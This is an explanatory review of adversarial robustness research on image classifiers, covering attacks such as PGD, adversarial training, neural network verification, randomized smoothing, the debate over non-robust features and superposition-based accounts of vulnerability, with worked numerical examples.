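# Uses of adversarial robustness methods outside security: features, invariances, attributions and training data

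## What attacks, robust training and verification compute

Adversarial robustness is the study of how well a machine learning model's output withstands small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. The field grew out of a 2013 finding that an otherwise accurate image classifier can mislabel a photograph after a change too faint for a person to notice. Mądry's lecture slides, *Machine Learning*, show the usual example, a photograph that a classifier labels "pig" with 91% confidence and, after the addition of a faint computed pattern, "airliner" with 99%. Attacks are programs that search for such patterns. Robust training produces models that withstand them, and verifiers try to prove that none exists for a given input.

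Engineers built attacks, robust training and verification to break or protect models, but each also computes information about the function from inputs to outputs that a model implements. That information can be useful outside security, an idea almost as old as the attacks themselves. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) presented a faster attack in *DeepFool* and noted that adversarial perturbations help in understanding which features a classifier uses. Mądry titled a large part of the slides "Adversarial Robustness Beyond Security" and recast the adversary as a "human critic" of what the model has learned.

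*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas et al., 2020) reviews the early work. It discusses three uses at length: interpretability, or understanding a model's decisions; transfer learning, in which a network trained on one task is the starting point for another; and distribution shift, in which the data a model is used on differ from its training data. It covers anomaly detection, privacy and fairness together in one paragraph.

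### Two definitions of an adversarial perturbation

A classifier takes an input x (a list of numbers such as pixel intensities), computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. A perturbation δ is a second list of numbers added to x. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues write the two common definitions of an adversarial perturbation as versions of one optimisation problem.

One version asks for the smallest change that flips the label:

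minimise ‖δ‖ subject to label(x + δ) ≠ label(x)

The size of the answer is the margin of the example, its distance from the nearest decision boundary, where two classes tie.

The other version fixes a perturbation budget ε in advance and asks for the most damage within it:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

L is the loss, which training minimizes. It is large when the model gives the correct label y a low probability. The worst perturbation within the budget may not change the model's predicted label, and it does not change it on an example where the model is robust.

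Both definitions need a norm, a rule for measuring the size of δ. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of all the changes, ignoring their signs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, give an example for images whose intensities are rescaled from 0 to 255 down to 0 to 1. An ℓ2 budget of 1.0 could then change one pixel by 255 on the original scale, or a thousand pixels by 8 each. A small norm is a rough proxy for "looks the same to a person". Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes nearly every pixel but barely changes how it looks to people.

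### A linear classifier worked by hand

A simple linear classifier shows what these quantities mean. Let the score be f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5. The label is positive when the score is above zero and negative when it is below. The weights are (3, 4) and the bias is −5. For the input (3, 1), the score is 9 + 4 − 5 = 8, so the label is positive. The decision boundary is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5.

For a linear classifier, the ℓ2 margin is the score divided by the length of the weight vector. Here the length is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the margin is 8/5 = 1.6. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give a closed form for the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary, −f(x)w/‖w‖², which is −(8/25)(3, 4) = (−0.96, −1.28). Adding it moves the input to (2.04, −0.28), where the score is zero. Their algorithm then lengthens the step by 2% to cross the boundary.

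The perturbation points in the opposite direction to the weights. It moves x₂ and x₁ in the ratio 4 to 3 because the score depends on them in that ratio. The direction of an attack therefore shows what the model is sensitive to, but it also depends on the norm. Under ℓ∞, the smallest perturbation that flips the classification lowers both numbers by 8/7, or about 1.14. Under ℓ1, it leaves x₁ unchanged and lowers x₂ by 2. An analyst who saw only the ℓ1 attack might wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores x₁.

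A step along (4, −3) does not change the score, since 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0. For example, the inputs (7, −2) and (403, −299) both score 8. This direction is an invariance of the classifier, meaning that the output stays the same however far the input moves along it. An ordinary attack would never find it, because attacks search for small changes with large effects, while finding an invariance requires searching for large changes with no effect.

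Within an ℓ2 budget ε around the input, the lowest score is 8 − 5ε. With ε = 1 it is 3, so every input within distance 1 gets the positive label. This guarantee comes from a bound on the whole region, without testing any perturbed inputs. The same kind of bound can show that some features determine a prediction whatever values the others take within the budget, which is the idea behind sufficient explanations.

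Finally, the margin measures how close an example lies to the boundary. The input (1, 1) has a score of 2 and a margin of 0.4, a quarter of the margin at (3, 1), so a smaller change flips the model's decision. Ranking examples by margin identifies those on which the decision is easiest to flip. These may not be the examples people find ambiguous, because the model's boundary may differ from where people would draw it.

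A neural network's score is a nonlinear function of its input, so the direction of greatest sensitivity varies from one input to the next, and no closed-form formula gives the margin or the lowest score in a region.

### Projected gradient descent

At each step, DeepFool ignores the bending and replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point. It applies the formula above, moves, and repeats until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found much smaller perturbations this way than an older one-step method did, though they note that the procedure is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

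The standard attack for the budget version of the problem is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the reference method. PGD uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which is a list of how fast the loss would rise if each number in the input rose. It holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input, using the same calculus that training uses to adjust the weights. Under an ℓ∞ budget, PGD runs as follows.

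1. Start from a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every number in the input by a fixed step α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. If any number has moved more than ε from its original value, set it back to the edge of the budget. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

On the linear classifier, take ε = 1.2 and α = 0.5, and start at (3, 1) itself to keep the arithmetic simple. Both gradient signs are negative. The first step gives (2.5, 0.5) with a score of 4.5, and the second gives (2, 0) with a score of 1. The third step would give (1.5, −0.5), which is 1.5 from the start in each coordinate, so the projection moves it back to (1.8, −0.2), where the score is −0.4 and the label has flipped.

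If the attack had stopped after two steps, the label would still have been positive, even though a perturbation that flips it existed. A failed attack therefore doesn't prove that no such perturbation exists. Mądry and colleagues report an example from a network trained to be robust on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With a perturbation budget of 8 intensity levels out of 255, the network's accuracy fell from 56.1% under a one-step attack to 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. They also started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several examples and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that PGD rarely misses much, though they concede that isolated worse points could exist. Caution is also warranted because, as Cohen and colleagues recount, stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work.

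Success is a different matter. When an attack does find a flip, anyone can run the model on the perturbed input and check.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues replace the loss on each example with the worst loss within the budget:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

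The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is training. For each batch, the program runs PGD on every example against the current weights, then updates the weights on the perturbed examples with their original labels. Danskin's theorem implies that such updates lower the worst-case loss when the functions are smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for ordinary networks, so the case for the method rests on experiments, in which the worst-case loss fell steadily.

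The attack settings were modest. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, the attack took 40 steps of 0.01 and could change each pixel by at most 0.3. For CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 255, it took 7 steps of 2 and could change each value by at most 8. A digit classifier with standard training scored 99.2% on clean images and 6.4% under a one-step attack. The adversarially trained classifier scored 89.3% under the strongest attack in the tests, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts.

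Some problems with adversarial training matter for its later uses. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted a single class for every input. Networks trained against a one-step attack with a large perturbation budget resisted that attack but not stronger ones. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out that robustness in one norm may not carry over to another, and they say adversarial training can take up to fifty times as much computation as standard training.

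Robust training also changes which features a model uses. To keep its loss low across the whole perturbation budget, the model has to do without non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on ordinary data but that small perturbations can reverse. Its accuracy on clean images often drops as a result. Findings about a robust model may therefore not hold for the deployed standard model.

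### Verifiers

A verifier tries to prove that a network satisfies a property, such as "the label stays positive", everywhere in a given input region. A failed attack cannot establish this. Cohen and colleagues divide verification methods into exact ones, which in principle always determine whether the property holds, and conservative ones, which either prove the property or return no verdict.

Exact methods exploit the structure of the most common network unit, the ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. When it is known which units are on and which are off, the whole network is linear and easy to analyse, but the number of on-off combinations can double with every unit. Finding the smallest perturbation that flips a ReLU network's decision is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) note in *Efficient Neural Network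 Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that Reluplex, an early exact verifier, could need several hours for one example on a network of 300 neurons.

Their own method, CROWN, is conservative and much faster. It first computes a range for each unit's input over the region, then finds two straight lines that bound the unit's output on that range, one from above and one from below. Working backwards from the final score, it replaces each unit with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the weight that multiplies it. At the input layer this leaves a single linear function that lies at or below the true score everywhere in the region. The lowest value of a linear function within a budget is its value at x minus ε times the dual norm of its coefficients. For an ℓ2 budget the dual norm is also ℓ2, which gives the earlier 8 − 5ε. For an ℓ∞ budget it is ℓ1, and the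 lowest score of the linear classifier is 8 − 7ε. If CROWN's lower bound is above zero, the label is safe. On one processor core, CROWN handled a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute.

Bounding the ReLU with straight lines makes verification faster, but the gap between the lines and the true curve loosens the bound. Consider a network with a single ReLU and the score s(x) = max(0, x) − 0.5x + 0.2, for x between −1 and 1. This equals 0.5|x| + 0.2, so it never drops below 0.2 and the label is always positive. If the verifier uses the flat line 0 as the lower line for the ReLU, which is a valid choice, the lower bound on the score becomes −0.5x + 0.2. This falls to −0.3 at x = 1, so the verifier cannot prove that the label stays positive. A lower line of 0.5x fixes this because the x terms cancel and leave 0.2. Splitting the region at x = 0 also works, because the ReLU is exactly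 linear on each half.

Current tools do both. They tune the slopes, and where the bound still fails, they split the problem and bound each piece, a strategy known as branch and bound. With enough time, splitting makes a conservative method exact. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for such tools on the 3,373 problems in its main track, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. For image classifiers of about 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the limit averaged about 100 seconds. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which descends from CROWN and runs on graphics processors, found 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately simple entry that ran PGD and then CROWN, tuning slopes but never splitting, found 1,007 counterexamples and only 544 proofs. Some of the gap arose because it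 competed on 17 benchmarks and the winner on 24. Even so, a plain attack came close to the best tool in the number of counterexamples found, while bounding without splitting produced far fewer proofs.

Timeouts remain common on hard cases. One team at the competition ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 problems, using six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. It left 2,994 problems undecided, including 14% of those for one network. Proofs are also harder to check than counterexamples, which can be confirmed by rerunning the network. A proof depends on the verifier's code being correct, and most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its numbers. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from one leading tool, and they name proofs that a second program could check as a longer-term goal.

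### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gets a guarantee for large networks by changing the classifier. Start from any base classifier f. The smoothed classifier g takes an input, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in it, and returns the class that f gives most often over all such noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues proved that if f returns the top class with probability at least p_A, and every other class with probability at most p_B, then the label from g cannot change within the ℓ2 radius

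R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With two classes this reduces to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The theorem assumes nothing about f. It is also the best possible result from those probabilities alone, because the worst case consistent with them is a linear classifier.

In the worked example, if σ = 1, the noisy score at (3, 1) has mean 8 and standard deviation 5, so it is positive with probability Φ(1.6), about 0.945. The certified radius is Φ⁻¹(0.945) = 1.6, which is exactly the margin.

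Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a network, so the procedure estimates it. It first guesses the top class from a small sample of noisy copies (100 in the experiments), then uses a much larger sample (100,000) to compute a lower confidence limit for p_A. If the limit is above one half, it returns the class and the radius; otherwise it abstains. In these runs the chance of certifying a false radius was at most 0.1%. Estimation shrinks the certified radius. If 945 of 1,000 noisy copies of (3, 1) came out positive, the lower limit at the same confidence would be about 0.92 and the certified radius about 1.4, compared with the true 1.6. An abstention or a small radius may therefore result from too few samples or from a nearby boundary.

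On ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs in a thousand classes, a smoothed network was correct and certified to an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on 49% of test images, and certification took 110 seconds per image. The certificate covers only g, the vote over noisy copies, and not f, the network that classifies each copy. An analyst who wants a guarantee about a particular deployed network therefore still needs a verifier.

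## Testing which features a classifier has learned

The faint pattern that an attack adds to a photograph might exploit an accident of one network's weights, or it might contain information that helps to tell the classes apart but that people don't see. To find out, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trained new classifiers on the patterns and tested those classifiers on ordinary photographs.

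### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, shifted and scaled so that it has mean zero and variance one over the data. A measure of how furry an image looks would count, and so would a faint texture that has no name. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

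E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

E stands for the average over the data. The feature is robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after the worst perturbation within the budget:

E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second, even when γ is zero. Standard training doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust useful features, since relying on any useful feature lowers the loss.

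The two measures can rank features differently. Suppose each input consists of two numbers. The first, x₁, equals the label in 90% of cases and its opposite in the rest. The second, x₂, is always 0.1 times the label. Scaled to variance one, the features are x₁ and 10x₂, and their usefulness is 0.8 and 1. If an attacker can change each number by up to 0.2, the worst change lowers the usefulness of the first feature by 0.2, to 0.6, and that of the second by 2, to −1. Without an attack, x₂ predicts the label perfectly, but a small perturbation can reverse its sign. A model trained only for accuracy on unperturbed inputs should therefore rely on x₂, while adversarial training pushes a model towards x₁.

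Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives the general rule that a linear feature's robust usefulness is its ordinary usefulness minus ε times the dual norm of the weights, divided by the feature's standard deviation before scaling. Goh also found a flaw in the definition, which appears when the data includes a third number, x₃, that is 0.1 or −0.1 at random and unrelated to the label. The mixture (x₁ + 10x₃)/√2 has a usefulness of 0.57 and a robust usefulness of about −1, so it counts as useful and non-robust, although all its predictive power comes from x₁, which is robust. The definition cannot separate such contaminated features from patterns like x₂, but the experiments can.

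### Keeping only the features of a robust model

The first experiment filters a training set so that only a robust model's features predict the label. For CIFAR-10 it runs as follows.

1. Train a robust model with adversarial training (here with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, for pixel values between 0 and 1).
2. For a training image x with label y, record the activations in the model's last layer before the class scores.
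3. Pick another training image at random and adjust its pixels by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, to bring its activations as close as possible to those of x.
4. Store the adjusted image with the label y, and repeat for the whole training set.
5. Train a new classifier on the stored images with standard training, and test it on the original test images.

The starting image is random, so whatever remains of it should not predict the label. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with a standard model in step 1. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, on clean images and under ℓ2 attacks of two sizes.

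| How the classifier was trained | Clean | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard training, images built with the robust model | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard training, images built with a standard model | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images gave standard training a good part of the robustness it otherwise lacks, so vulnerability depends partly on the data. The control shows that the rebuilding step does not produce robustness by itself. The control images mostly look like the random starting image, so their labels seem wrong, yet a classifier trained on them reached 87.7% accuracy. Classifiers with a different architecture from the source model gave the same results, so the images do not simply encode the source model's weights.

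The robustness in the third row is less well established than the accuracy. It fell by no more than two points under ℓ2 attacks of up to 2,500 steps. However, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found only limited robustness in classifiers trained this way when testing them with AutoAttack, a more reliable set of attacks, under an ℓ∞ budget. The filter is also approximate, because the method uses gradient descent to match the features that the robust model uses and assumes that this does not change any others.

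### Training on images that look mislabelled

The second experiment isolates the perturbations themselves.

1. Train a standard classifier.
2. For each training image, choose a target class t. In the random version, every class is equally likely. In the fixed version, t is always the next class on the list, so that every cat gets the target "deer" and every dog the target "frog".
3. Run PGD for 100 steps within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, lowering the classifier's loss for class t.
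4. Store the perturbed image with the label t.
5. Train a new classifier on these images alone, and test it on ordinary, unperturbed test images with their true labels.

To a person, every label in the fixed version is wrong. A classifier that learned from the visible content would call cats deer and score close to zero. On CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%, the new classifier scored 43.7% after training on the fixed version and 63.3% after training on the random one. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect, the scores were 64.4% and 87.9%, respectively. Training on the original images gives 95.3% on CIFAR-10 and 96.6% on the ImageNet version.

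The two-number example shows why test accuracy in the fixed version reveals which feature a learner has picked up. The input (1, 0.1) has the label +1 and the target −1. A perturbation that lowers each number by 0.2 turns it into (0.8, −0.1), which goes into the new training set with the label −1. Throughout that set, x₂ has the right sign for the new label and x₁ usually has the wrong one. A learner that picks up x₂ will be right on every clean test input, while one that picks up x₁ will be right on 10% of them.

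When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with a robust model, the new classifier learned the visible content of the images in the fixed version. It scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% when they counted the next class on the list as correct. With a standard source model, the figures were 43.7% and 16.2%. On CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later, the new classifiers scored 44% after training on the fixed version and 55% after training on the random one, so they had not merely adapted to one much-used test set. The team also trained five architectures on the fixed version. Those that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the source model's adversarial examples, which suggests that attacks transfer between models because the models learn similar non-robust features.

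In the fixed version, the new classifier was trained only on images whose visible content did not match their labels, so anything it learned about the true classes must have come from the perturbations. PGD perturbations of that standard model therefore contain patterns that correlate with the target class in ordinary photographs, and a standard learner can pick up these patterns even when a plainly visible cue indicates a different class.

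The 43.7% does not measure how much of the original classifier's accuracy depends on non-robust features, because both kinds of cue agreed in that classifier's training data. We can also infer little from one successful attack method about the perturbations that other methods would find. Whether a feature is "useful" depends on the dataset. A pattern introduced by how people gathered or processed the photographs would pass this test as easily as a feature of cats and dogs.

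### Leakage, bugs and distillation

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published a set of comments on the paper, with replies. One concerned the random version of the relabelled data. In *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), Goh asked whether the perturbations also carried faint traces of robust features. In the two-number example they would. With random targets, x₁ starts out unrelated to the new label, but the attack can shift it by 0.2 towards the target every time, which leaves a correlation of 0.2 for a learner to find. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten features that were provably robust and got 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set from the random version, and 6.8% from the fixed version. The first figure is a lower limit on the leak, since nonlinear robust features might recover more. The fair comparison is with the 63.3% that the full classifier reached. (Goh compares it with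 88%, which is the ImageNet figure.)

This objection does not apply to the fixed version, where x₁ starts with a correlation of −0.8 with the new label. The attack can raise that correlation only to −0.6, so a learner that used x₁ would still do badly on clean images. The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that it had designed the fixed version for this reason. Goh's contaminated features are not a problem for this version either, because an attack would flip only their useless part, and the learner would associate the useful part with the wrong class. The 43.7% is therefore the figure to rely on.

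Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples carry no useful pattern. The method attacks one classifier while ten others, trained on the same task from different random starts, hold it back. Each step lowers this sum:

L(f, x, t) + the average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

The first term pushes the classifier f towards the target class t. The second keeps the ten classifiers fᵢ on the true class y, which discourages changes that would push classifiers in general towards t. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8 intensity levels out of 255, these examples fooled f 98.6% of the time, almost as often as PGD did. They made a newly trained classifier predict t 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD.

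Nakkiran then repeated the fixed relabelling experiment with these examples. The new classifier scored 2.5% on the true labels and 75.9% on the shifted ones, so it had learned only the visible content. Ordinary PGD examples gave 23.7% and 40.4% in the same setting. The classifier trained on them had learned something about the true classes from the perturbations but relied more on the visible content, the reverse of the preference that Ilyas and colleagues found. Nakkiran used a smaller network and a different norm from the original experiment, so how strongly a classifier favours non-robust features evidently varies with such choices.

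A toy problem gives a clearer example of such bugs. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can resist changes of 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But when Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, changes of 0.01 flipped its predictions on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network. The vulnerability in this case came from fitting mislabelled examples rather than from a hidden predictive pattern.

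Engstrom and colleagues accepted that bugs exist and said they had never claimed otherwise. They had claimed that fixing bugs would not remove adversarial examples, since some arise from useful patterns. They added that some examples neither transfer between models nor help a new model learn the true classes, which fits their view that transfer comes from shared features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and uses "adversarial bugs" for samples that exploit blind spots of one particular set of weights. The relabelling experiment can therefore be used to test each attack method separately. If a new model learns the true classes from an attack's relabelled output, that attack manipulates useful features. If it learns only the shifted labels, the attack may be finding bugs, or the visible cue may have kept the model from learning a weak pattern.

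A third comment, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019), questioned whether perturbations were needed. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, used it to relabel the 50,000 training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered images with the wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the correctly labelled test set. Wallace attributes this to distillation, since the labels come from a trained model and even the wrong ones contain information about what it has learned. For instance, if the first network labels a horse on grass as a frog, the new network learns to associate green with frogs.

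Wallace's result means that learning from mislabelled images does not, on its own, prove anything about non-robust features. However, it does not account for the fixed version, in which the label depends only on the true class. Those labels carry no information about the source model, so any distillation has to happen through the perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues also pointed out that a new model learns nothing about the true classes from Nakkiran's examples, even though these agree with the source model's predictions just as well as PGD's do.

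### Features that only some learners can use

Li and colleagues objected in 2023 that a meaningless mark stamped on every training image of one class would be "useful" by the definition above. They proposed a stricter standard, by which a feature is truly useful only if several different ways of learning can use it.

They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 with the matching procedure from the first experiment. On each version they trained one network with labels and three without. The three without labels used contrastive learning, which teaches a network to recognise altered copies of the same image; masked image modelling, which teaches it to fill in hidden patches; and a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached when trained on natural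 images. The worst ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Non-robust features did well with labelled training and poorly with the other three methods. Adversarial examples made under one method also rarely transferred to another.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. This narrows the original claim without contradicting it, because they also found, as Ilyas and colleagues had, that a model trained with labels can use these patterns to predict the classes of new photographs. They disagree about whether such patterns should be called real. The low ratio also has an explanation that is less damaging to the original claim. A method trained without labels gains little from encoding a faint pattern when more prominent content is enough for its task, so the ratio may reflect what those methods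 encode more than what the pattern contains. Still, anyone who treats a standard classifier's non-robust features as facts about a class of objects should expect some of them to disappear when the training method changes.

### How small interferences add up

The relabelling experiment treats a network as a black box. A rival account attributes vulnerability to adversarial examples to how the network stores its features. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition, the storing of more features than a layer has dimensions, could make networks vulnerable. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argued that superposition might be the main cause.

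Suppose a layer stores each feature i as a direction vᵢ of length one, so that its activations are h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where aᵢ is how active feature i is. To read off feature j, later layers project h onto vⱼ:

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ over i ≠ j of aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

The sum is interference, which is zero if all directions are at right angles to each other. A layer with d dimensions can have at most d such directions, so if it represents more than d features, some must overlap. On ordinary inputs most features are inactive and the overlaps have mixed signs, so the interference stays small, and the network can learn a negative bias that cancels it.

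An attacker can choose changes to other features so that their contributions to the reading of feature j all have the same sign. Suppose 100 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, positively or negatively, and the activation of each changes by 0.05. Each change then shifts the reading of feature j by 0.005 in one direction or the other. If the signs of the changes are random, the shifts mostly cancel and the total is typically around 0.05 (√100 × 0.005). If the attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of the overlap, the total is 0.5. A bias of −0.2 would suppress a total of 0.05 but not one of 0.5.

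How the total grows with the number of overlapping features depends on the norm used to limit the perturbation. As with any linear score, the largest total is ε times the dual norm of the overlaps cᵢ = vⱼ · vᵢ. If the attacker can change every activation by ε, the largest total is ε Σ|cᵢ|, which grows in proportion to the number of overlapping features. If the changes together have ℓ2 size ε, it is ε√(Σcᵢ²), which grows with the square root of that number. For M directions spread evenly over d dimensions, the squared overlaps sum to M/d, counting a feature's overlap of 1 with itself, so a perturbation of ℓ2 size ε can change a reading by up to ε√(M/d). With 100 features in 20 dimensions, that is about 2.2ε, compared with ε when each feature has its own dimension.

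A factor of 2.2 is modest, but Gorton and Lewis argue that the effect compounds, because false activations at one layer become inputs that the attack can exploit at the next.

### Intervening on superposition and on robustness

The main experiments use a toy network in which superposition can be measured. The network compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and is trained to reconstruct the input. It stores more features when they are zero more often. Dividing the sum of its squared weights by the number of hidden units gives roughly the number of features per dimension, because the weight vector of a stored feature has length about one.

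Gorton and Lewis first varied superposition and measured its effect on robustness. They trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was active between 10% and 100% of the time, then attacked them with a one-step ℓ2 attack 10% as large as the average input. Networks with more features per dimension were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where the features had settled into opposite pairs. In such a pair, an active feature pushes its partner's reading below zero, and the ReLU then sets that reading to zero. The experiment is confounded because changing how often features are active also changes the test data.

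The reverse experiment avoids that problem. With the data kept the same, networks trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs had fewer features per dimension than standard networks. The average overlap between features was about twice as large in a standard network as in a robust one. Robust networks were also often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the overlaps must matter as well as their number.

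No one has a way to set the level of superposition in a real image classifier, so with ResNet18 trained on ImageNet they could test only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse. They could not measure superposition directly either, so as a proxy they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active entries in a much larger dictionary. More superposition should make the activations harder to rebuild. With the number of active entries held fixed, autoencoders rebuilt the activations of robust models more accurately than those of the standard model. PGD also raised the average number of active entries at the last stage of the network from 126 to 351, as one would expect if an attack works by activating many features at once.

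The weakest part of the evidence is the use of reconstruction error as a proxy for superposition. Gorton and Lewis say they know of no other change that would lower this error, but robust training could also lower it by concentrating a layer's activity in fewer directions. The activations would then be easier to reconstruct however much the features overlapped. The toy result shows that superposition and robustness each affect the other, while the ResNet18 result shows only that robust training lowers the reconstruction error, which superposition would also affect.

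### Predicting attacks from overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested whether overlaps predict the shape of an attack. In their artificial task each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence in total. The correct answer is therefore known after any perturbation. A linear network compresses the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes and then computes the class scores. To raise the score of class k over class j, the best ℓ2 perturbation is

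δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

where Wₑ is the compressing matrix and wₖ and wⱼ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. Each input number changes in proportion to its class's overlap with wₖ − wⱼ, so the attack also alters evidence for classes that have nothing to do with the switch.

PGD found perturbations very close to this formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because in any linear network the formula is the gradient of the score difference, and PGD follows gradients whether or not features overlap. Two other results are stronger evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts at each attack size produced no perturbation that changed the prediction without changing the correct answer. Attacks also transferred more often between networks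 that arranged their features similarly. With independent inputs, networks from different random starts arranged their classes differently and 5% of attacks transferred, compared with 98% when correlated inputs forced nearly the same arrangement each time.

The team then trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, with a narrow layer before the class scores. An attack that changed the predicted class from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", consistent with the overlaps between those classes in the final layer. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and measured effects on classes not involved in the attack was 0.89 with a layer 2 units wide and 0.16 with one 10 units wide. The 2-unit network classified clean images poorly, with 58.7% accuracy compared with 89.3%. Strong weight decay, a penalty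 on large weights, had a similar effect without a narrow layer. It cut the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

Overlaps in the last layer thus explain much about attacks on heavily compressed networks but little about attacks on less compressed ones. Earlier layers might contribute more, but their features have no known labels to check against. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, and leave open other causes.

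### When robust training adds features

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) found that robust training does not always reduce superposition, though it should if superposition were the main cause. Their measure also starts from a sparse autoencoder. It takes each dictionary entry's share of the total activation and converts the entropy of those shares into an effective number of features. Four entries used equally count as four features. If one of the four takes 97% of the activation and the others 1% each, they count as about 1.2. Superposition is this number divided by the number of neurons, and a ratio above one means features must share dimensions.

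Bereska and colleagues applied PGD training to networks of several types and sizes. The effective number of features rose by up to a factor of two on two-class problems and fell by up to 60% on ten-class problems. Networks with 8 hidden units lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained features even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their features, while the number in the deepest layers grew up to fourfold. They conclude that networks with spare capacity become robust by adding features, while networks without it have to remove some.

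This result and the ResNet18 result of Gorton and Lewis could both be right. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so it strains the capacity of a network of that size far more than CIFAR-10 does. The two measures also differ. The effective number of features reflects how evenly a network spreads its activity over the dictionary, not how much the directions overlap, so a robust network might use more features but arrange them to interfere less. By the paper's definition, extra features add to superposition in the harmful sense only once they outnumber the neurons. Bereska and colleagues warn that their counts depend on the autoencoder's settings and support only comparisons. Even so, their finding rules out the simple rule that more robust networks always have less superposition.

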